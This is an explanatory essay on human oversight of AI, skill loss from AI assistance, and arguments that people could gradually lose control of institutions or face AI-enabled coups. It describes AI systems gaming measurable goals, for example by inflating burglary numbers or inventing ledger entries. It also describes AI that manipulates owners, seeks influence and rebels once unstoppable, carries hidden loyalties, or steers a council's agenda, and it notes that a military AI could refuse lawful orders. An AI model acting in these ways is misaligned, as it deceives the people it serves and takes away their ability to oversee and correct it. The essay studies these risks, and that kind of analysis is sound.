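The clearest recent study of skill loss concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths that might turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for spotting these growths but still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the system arrived with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at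 least one growth fell by about a fifth, from 28.4% to 22.4%. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The study was not a randomised experiment, so something else may have caused part of the fall. The centres were also busier in the second period, with 1,382 examinations, including those with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried doctors may find fewer growths. Even if AI was the cause, spotting a growth on a moving image depends on trained attention, and a treasurer's judgement about a loan or a lawyer's reading of a statute may fade more slowly. The result is a good reason to measure skills in other professions, but not a reason to assume that they would also fall by one-fifth.

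Evidence from accounting is less precise but closer to the institutions described here. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm that had automated its records of clients' buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly, which they had not noticed while the software was running. The case shows that an institution can lose a skill without knowing it, but a case study based largely on interviews can't show how common the problem is.

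Beginners may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey, some of whom practised mathematics with a chatbot. They did 48% better on the practice problems than students without the chatbot, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took without it. A version that gave hints largely avoided the harm. Junior accountants are older and have more to lose by not learning, but an agent that hands them a finished reconciliation is more like the chatbot that gave answers than the one that gave hints.

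### Green's argument that oversight rules can make things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee these algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. The policies then legitimise faulty systems, because an agency can answer any objection by pointing to the official who reviews the results. They also shift blame from those who bought the system to the official who failed to correct it, much as in Elish's moral crumple zones.

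Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency that wants to use an algorithm. The agency would first have to show that the algorithm was suitable for the decision at all, and give evidence that the planned oversight would work. The public could then review the agency's case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

Some evidence suggests that he is too pessimistic about reviewers. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare office in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. Software gives each report a risk score, and for a time a technical fault made some scores wrong. The staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, although they did not know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's permission to disagree.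 They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had information besides the score.

Article 14 is only one of the AI Act's safeguards. Providers of high-risk systems must also manage risks, test for accuracy and keep records. Under the Commission's draft, a system does not count as safer merely because a person reviews its output. These points answer only part of Green's objection, because the Act does not generally require deployers to test whether their own reviewers catch errors.

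Green's demand for evidence seems right, and it needn't be hard to meet. A bank could run an experiment like the one with the Pakistani doctors on its own loan officers in a week. His proposal for public approval fits government agencies better than companies, where the board would have to take the public's place. An armed force that keeps its methods secret would find the proposal difficult to adopt.

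### Comparing the remedies

The child welfare staff could correct the software because they had independent information and enough authority to disagree with it. Other institutions could aim to give overseers both, but no single measure provides everything they need.

| Remedy | What it mainly supplies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logged prompts and answers | Information | Somebody has to read them |
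| Limits on volume | Time | Slows the work down |
| Seeded errors | Practice, and information about the reviewers | Real errors may look different |
| Independent models | Information | Models share some errors |
| Regular work without AI | Skill | Costs output |
| Tested procedures for taking work back | Authority that staff can use | Goes out of date |

Logs are easy to keep, and the humanities grantees won their case largely because a spreadsheet had preserved the question ChatGPT was asked. But logs help mostly after the damage is done, unless someone regularly reviews a sample of them.

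An institution can act earlier by limiting how many cases an AI agent sends for review. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and a reviewer can concentrate for six hours a day, she can handle 18 cases. An agent that produces 180 cases a day needs ten reviewers, and if the institution has only three, it should limit the agent to 54 cases a day. Managers will dislike this because they lose much of the speed they paid for. They could reserve full review for the decisions that are hardest to reverse, such as payments to new suppliers.

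Seeded errors are deliberate mistakes that an institution mixes into the work to see whether reviewers notice. Airports already do something similar by showing baggage screeners artificial images of weapons, partly because people tend to overlook rare things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for tools in images of cluttered bags. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. Seeding makes errors more common, which may keep reviewers alert.

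Planting errors also lets an organization estimate how many real errors a reviewer misses, which it can't do from approval rates. Suppose a finance department plants 50 errors in a month's entries and the reviewer catches 35, or 70%. If she also finds 14 real errors, there were probably about 14 ÷ 0.7 = 20, and she missed about six. With only 50 planted errors, this estimate is rough, and the true total could easily be anywhere from 17 to 25. The estimate will also be too low if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones. The department must remove every planted error before it pays anyone, and an armed force should plant errors only in exercises.

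An independent model is most useful for showing a reviewer which cases to check. If two models from different developers disagree about an invoice, she can open that invoice first. Their agreement is weaker evidence because their errors are correlated, so she should still check a random sample of the cases where they agree.

Among these remedies, only regular work without AI directly preserves the ability to do the whole job. An accountant could close one small subsidiary's books by hand each quarter, and a military staff could write every fifth exercise plan without software. But the Polish doctors were still doing many examinations without AI when their results fell, so occasional practice may not be enough. An institution should measure performance in these sessions and add more if it declines.

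Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to stop a high-risk system in a safe state. That would be difficult with a treasury agent on the day before wages are due, because stopping the agent would also stop the wages. The treasurer can use her authority to stop it only if people are ready to take over. A company could test this twice a year by switching the agent off without warning and recording how long staff take to make the day's payments, which passwords they can't find and which steps nobody remembers. If they can't finish by the end of the day, the treasurer should know that before she needs to stop the agent.

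## The argument that delegation could become irreversible

If a company's staff can no longer make its payments without an AI agent, it can usually hire people who can, but only while other companies still train them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider what would happen if AI replaced people in almost all the work of companies, governments and armies. They argue that people could permanently lose control of these institutions through many small, individually sensible decisions, even if no AI system tried to seize power.

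*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes how much influence people have at a given time from how likely they are to lose it permanently. Suppose one ministry lets an AI system run all its benefit payments for a year while it trains new staff. Its officials have little influence that year, but they will probably get it back. Officials at another ministry overrule their AI system every week, but the ministry has closed its training school and its last experts are about to retire. These officials have more influence now but are much more likely to lose it permanently.

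### Institutions need people

Kulveit and colleagues start from the claim that economies and states serve people fairly well, partly because they can't run without people. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, but also simply by doing the work. Pay for labour makes up about 60% of US economic output and consumer spending about 70%, so companies mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse orders to shoot.

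History gives this premise some support. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* describes how industry brought workers together in cities, where they could organise strikes, while states came to depend on mass taxation and on citizens' willingness to fight. Citizens could then do governments serious harm by refusing to cooperate, although historians haven't settled on a single theory of what caused democracy. Kulveit and colleagues also point to "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one, so a government doesn't necessarily turn against its people when it needs their taxes less.

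Critics object that institutions never served people well. Gilens and Page (2014), in *Testing Theories of American Politics*, examined 1,779 US policy questions and concluded that a majority of citizens generally lost when it disagreed with economic elites or organised interests. Other political scientists dispute how often the two sides disagreed. Kulveit and colleagues reply that they claim only a fair degree of alignment between institutions and people, and that even terrible governments eventually collapsed if they couldn't meet people's basic needs.

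The objection may strengthen the argument. If votes already count for little, people's main protection is that institutions need their work, and AI would remove that protection. Pensioners are a better counterexample. They no longer work, but rich democracies still pay them generously, largely because they vote. It is unclear whether those votes would still protect them if the government needed nobody's work.

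### AI would have to replace most work, including new work

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to other jobs. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for those other jobs too. Training an accountant takes years, but a company can copy an AI system as soon as it has the computers to run it. Students and employers may stop investing in a skill before AI masters it, because they expect the skill to be worthless soon.

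Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes for people in such an economy. In the milder one, people receive plenty of money from shares or the state but have less and less control over what the economy does. In the worse one, businesses run by AI outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford necessities.

This premise is a forecast. Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, but no AI model tested that summer could reliably close a company's books without supervision. Unreliable systems also lose business, and few owners would tolerate losses like those at Luna's shop for long.

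Competition can reward faults that make a company money, such as the unpaid refunds in Claude Opus 5's simulated business, even though it removes those that lose money. Fixing visible faults quickly could also leave people less alarmed than they should be. In an early version of the argument, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that if people stop small failures promptly, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to act (*What failure looks like*, 2019).

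### Rivalry punishes those who hold back

Suppose two freight companies use the same AI system to plan routes and set prices. One employs people to review the decisions, and the other saves that money and grows 5% faster each year. If they start at the same size, the second company is about twice as large as the first after 14 years. Managers at the first company may drop human review to keep up, even if they value it.

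A law that made both companies keep reviewers would remove the disadvantage. The premise is therefore strongest where no authority can bind all the rivals, as between states at war. Kulveit and colleagues favour such laws but point out that the more a rule costs, the more companies gain by evading it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, also raises the possibility that teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflected human values.

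So far, however, adoption has been fairly slow. The share of US firms that reported using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that rate it would take almost nine more years to reach 75%, and using AI for something involves much less delegation than letting an agent run a department. Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

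Slow adoption gives institutions time to test their safeguards, but it doesn't refute an argument about gradual change. McKinsey's profit figure is stronger evidence against the argument. The share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%, although many more large companies were using agents. If agents already gave companies a large advantage, that share should probably have risen. Goldman Sachs also took AI coding tools away from most of its traders, which suggests that its managers didn't expect to lose much business by restricting them.

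Profits from a new technology can take years to appear, and Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI more capable than today's. So for ordinary companies, punishment for holding back is still mostly a forecast. The evidence is stronger for armed forces. The Pentagon's 2026 targeting guidance warns that the speed of future wars may require fully autonomous systems.

### People lose the means to take control back

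An institution can reverse a delegation only if somebody can still do the work, and skills may fade when software takes over. Institutions may also lose knowledge that nobody in particular owns. In a model from MIT, people learn less because AI agents give them good answers, so their society's stock of general knowledge shrinks. Moderately accurate AI can leave people in the model better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. The model also has a tipping point, a level of general knowledge that a community has to stay above. The model simplifies society, and nobody has measured where a real tipping point might lie.

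Christiano gave another reason in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He argued that by the time people wanted to reverse the changes, AI systems would be doing almost everything and would not want the changes reversed. This assumes that AI systems would have such preferences and act on them. The argument about lost skills doesn't depend on that assumption, because a ministry that relies on an obedient AI system can also end up with nobody who knows how to do its work.

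### Whether owners and voters would keep control

The law still favors human control. An AI system can't be a director of a Delaware company, and Andon Labs could close Luna's shop tomorrow. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes an objection from the economist Tyler Cowen, that people will own AI systems and therefore control them. Mowshowitz replies that many owners will let their systems act alone because this works better, and that these owners will outcompete those who insist on approving everything.

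In a 2019 essay, Christiano suggests how owners could keep every legal right and still lose control. AI can pursue easily measured goals by trying a huge number of strategies and keeping those that work. Reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime, and increasing an investor's wealth on paper is easier to measure than increasing her real control over resources. In his scenario, investors own more and more profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, but AI advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded.

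Suppose a city tells an AI system to cut reported burglaries by 20%. The easiest method might be to make the report form so long that victims give up halfway through. The mayor sees the number fall and voters re-elect her, so she has no reason to switch the system off, even though she could do so at any time.

The invented transactions in AccountingBench were a small version of this. But permanently misleading the owners of most companies would be much harder than making a false ledger entry, because owners can hire auditors to check the bank balance directly. Christiano forecasts that people will fix such problems for a while, until the whole system becomes too complicated for humans to reason about.

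The more drastic second half of his essay argues that training might produce AI systems that seek influence for its own sake, because such systems would also do well in training. They would behave helpfully as long as people could stop them. Then, during a war or a cyberattack, many could fail or rebel at once, leaving the people who depended on them unable to recover. The takeover might also be quiet, with a general discovering one day that nobody carries out his orders. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI systems seeking influence, since it also applies to systems that do what their users ask.

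They also cite Beren Millidge's historical argument against relying on ownership. England's landed aristocrats began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. This is a good warning for someone whose wealth is a house and a pension, but it is weaker for the owners of AI companies, who would be in the entrepreneurs' position.

### How losses in the economy, the state and culture reinforce one another

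If AI took most people's wages, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, which would no longer depend on its citizens for taxes. Suppose a government raises $600 billion a year from workers. If they all strike for a month, it loses $50 billion in taxes, as well as their work. After automation, it collects nothing from them and pays them $600 billion a year. It would lose no taxes or work if they went on strike, and it could threaten to stop their payments.

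AI companies could also use their profits to influence the politicians who tax and regulate them. They could try to change public opinion too, especially if AI systems wrote most of the news and entertainment. Tobacco companies did both for decades with human lobbyists and advertisers.

Kulveit and colleagues add an example of culture spreading through AI models. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed an emotional and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations online, the posts became training data, and models from other developers could later imitate Sydney when given a few lines of instructions. The personality did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models could easily reproduce it.

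Plenty of evidence shows that money, politics and culture affect one another. It is less certain that these effects would make a loss of control worse, because each area can also correct the others. For example, scientists and campaigners eventually changed public opinion about smoking, and governments restricted tobacco advertising. Kulveit and colleagues expect such corrections to weaken when AI has replaced people in all three areas at once, which has never happened.

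### A council that keeps its seats

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make this loss measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report for the research organisation RAND. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. In that theory, a decisive coalition is a group that can settle a decision if its members agree, whatever everyone else wants. The coalition is minimal if removing any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how many people and how many AI systems belong to minimal decisive coalitions.

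Suppose a town council has three human members and decides by majority, so any two of them can decide a vote. The council then adds two AI members that run on the same model and always vote alike. A majority is now three votes out of five. People still hold most of the seats, but they can outvote the AI members only if all three vote together. If each person votes independently and is equally likely to vote either way, the AI members win seven times out of eight.

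If the council adds two more copies, the AI members have four of the seven votes and always win. Anna, Ben and Carla still attend, speak and vote, but they can no longer change a result. The voting rule alone would not reveal this, because any four members can form a majority, and 34 of the 35 possible four-member majorities include at least one person. Somebody also has to check whether the AI members ever disagree.

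Moon and Boudreaux call this route AI enfranchisement. People can also lose control because institutions remove them from decisions, or because AI systems choose which options reach them. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux describes this last route, agenda control, as the most subtle. It needs no AI votes at all. Suppose the council has only its three human members, who must decide how to spend a surplus:

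| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Clinic | Road | Tax cut |
| Ben | Road | Tax cut | Clinic |
| Carla | Tax cut | Clinic | Road |

An AI adviser sets the order in which a council votes on a clinic, a road and a tax cut. If the council first chooses between the clinic and the road, the clinic wins but then loses to the tax cut. If it starts with the road and the tax cut, the road wins but then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the clinic and the tax cut, the tax cut wins but then loses to the road. The adviser can therefore get any of the three results, even though the members vote honestly every time. Human chairs have long used the same trick, but a council can question its chair or elect another one.

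The model ends with a single minimal coalition, such as the four AI members, deciding everything. Boudreaux gives three reasons people might be unable to leave this state. The AI systems would have to agree to return power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many decisions would be complicated and expensive. He suggests tracking how often people override AI recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks each system handles.

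The model shows how to measure a loss of control, but it isn't evidence that one is happening. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that governments consider a minimum number of people in decisive coalitions for matters such as military operations. The town council example shows that such a rule would need to guarantee people seats and enough votes to change the result.

### Sahoo's forecast

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) gives dates for the loss of human control in a scenario where governments rely on AI more capable than today's. These systems draw attention to dramatic crises, so governments neglect slower and more serious problems. Human deliberation begins to look slow and expensive, and officials delegate more. With less practice, they become worse at challenging the AI, which gives them another reason to delegate.

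In Sahoo's main equation, people who delegate every decision to AI lose 8% of their capacity to challenge it each year, and those who delegate fewer lose proportionally less. They lose another 9% a year if they don't use that capacity. If they delegate everything and never practise, they lose 17% a year and have about 2% left after 20 years. If they delegate half and keep practising, they lose 4% a year and still have about 44%. In Sahoo's simulations, governments pass the point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 25 to 35 years if they have ordinary safeguards such as a formal way to challenge decisions.

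The dates follow from the rates Sahoo chose, which he bases on research into outsourcing and skill loss. He also describes a check against historical data, but nobody has been able to test the whole chain because no government of the kind he imagines exists. In his equation, capacity can fall or stay level but never rise, although real institutions sometimes recover it by hiring and training people. Sahoo's chain is best read as a hypothesis about how the loss might happen.

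### Rule by a few people with loyal AI

A single human ruler who made every decision would also fit the end state in RAND's model. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how delegation could produce such a ruler. Today even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. If AI systems and robots could do all their jobs, a ruler would no longer need their consent.

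In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. If citizens respond with a general strike, AI can do their work too. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way, so the head of state might not need many robots.

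The head of an AI company could also have its AI staff build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones. Some of those models might eventually control weapons. A few people might instead keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a takeover.

Forethought and Kulveit and colleagues share the premise that rulers behave better when they need people, which has the same historical support in both arguments. The rest of Forethought's argument is a forecast that requires AI far beyond today's, better than the top human experts at matters such as strategy and weapons design.

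A coup requires somebody who wants power and AI that obeys them, at least for a time, but gradual disempowerment requires neither. People as a whole could lose control even if every manager and minister wanted to keep people in charge and every AI system followed its instructions. A coup would also probably be noticed, at least once it had succeeded, whereas people might not be able to tell when a gradual loss of control had become permanent.

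### Why a remedy for one danger can worsen the other

To prevent coups, Forethought recommends that AI developers share their best systems with several independent groups. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and avoid a single central AI project unless other risks make it necessary. These measures stop one group from getting too far ahead, but they also create more rivals with powerful AI, and each rival has a reason to let its systems act faster and with less review. Mowshowitz fears this kind of competition even if every AI system obeys its user.

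Kulveit and colleagues suggest countering gradual disempowerment by limiting what AI may decide, taxing the money it earns and coordinating between countries. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps and say that nobody has "a concrete plausible plan" for preventing disempowerment altogether. Somebody would also have to be strong enough to enforce the limits, and a government that decided which companies could use AI and paid most people's incomes would be a very attractive target for a coup.

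Obedience raises a similar conflict. Forethought wants AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup, which seems sensible. But a military AI system that can refuse orders can also refuse a lawful one by mistake, overruling an elected government. The Pentagon's lawyers made a related complaint about Claude.

A country could reduce both dangers by requiring several officers from different commands to approve any large use of military AI, and by keeping enough trained people to do the work if the officers refuse. This would follow Forethought's rule that no single person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup, and it would keep people in decisive coalitions, as Moon and Boudreaux recommend. It would also make the country's forces slower than those of a rival that didn't require such approval, so governments would accept it more readily if their rivals did the same.
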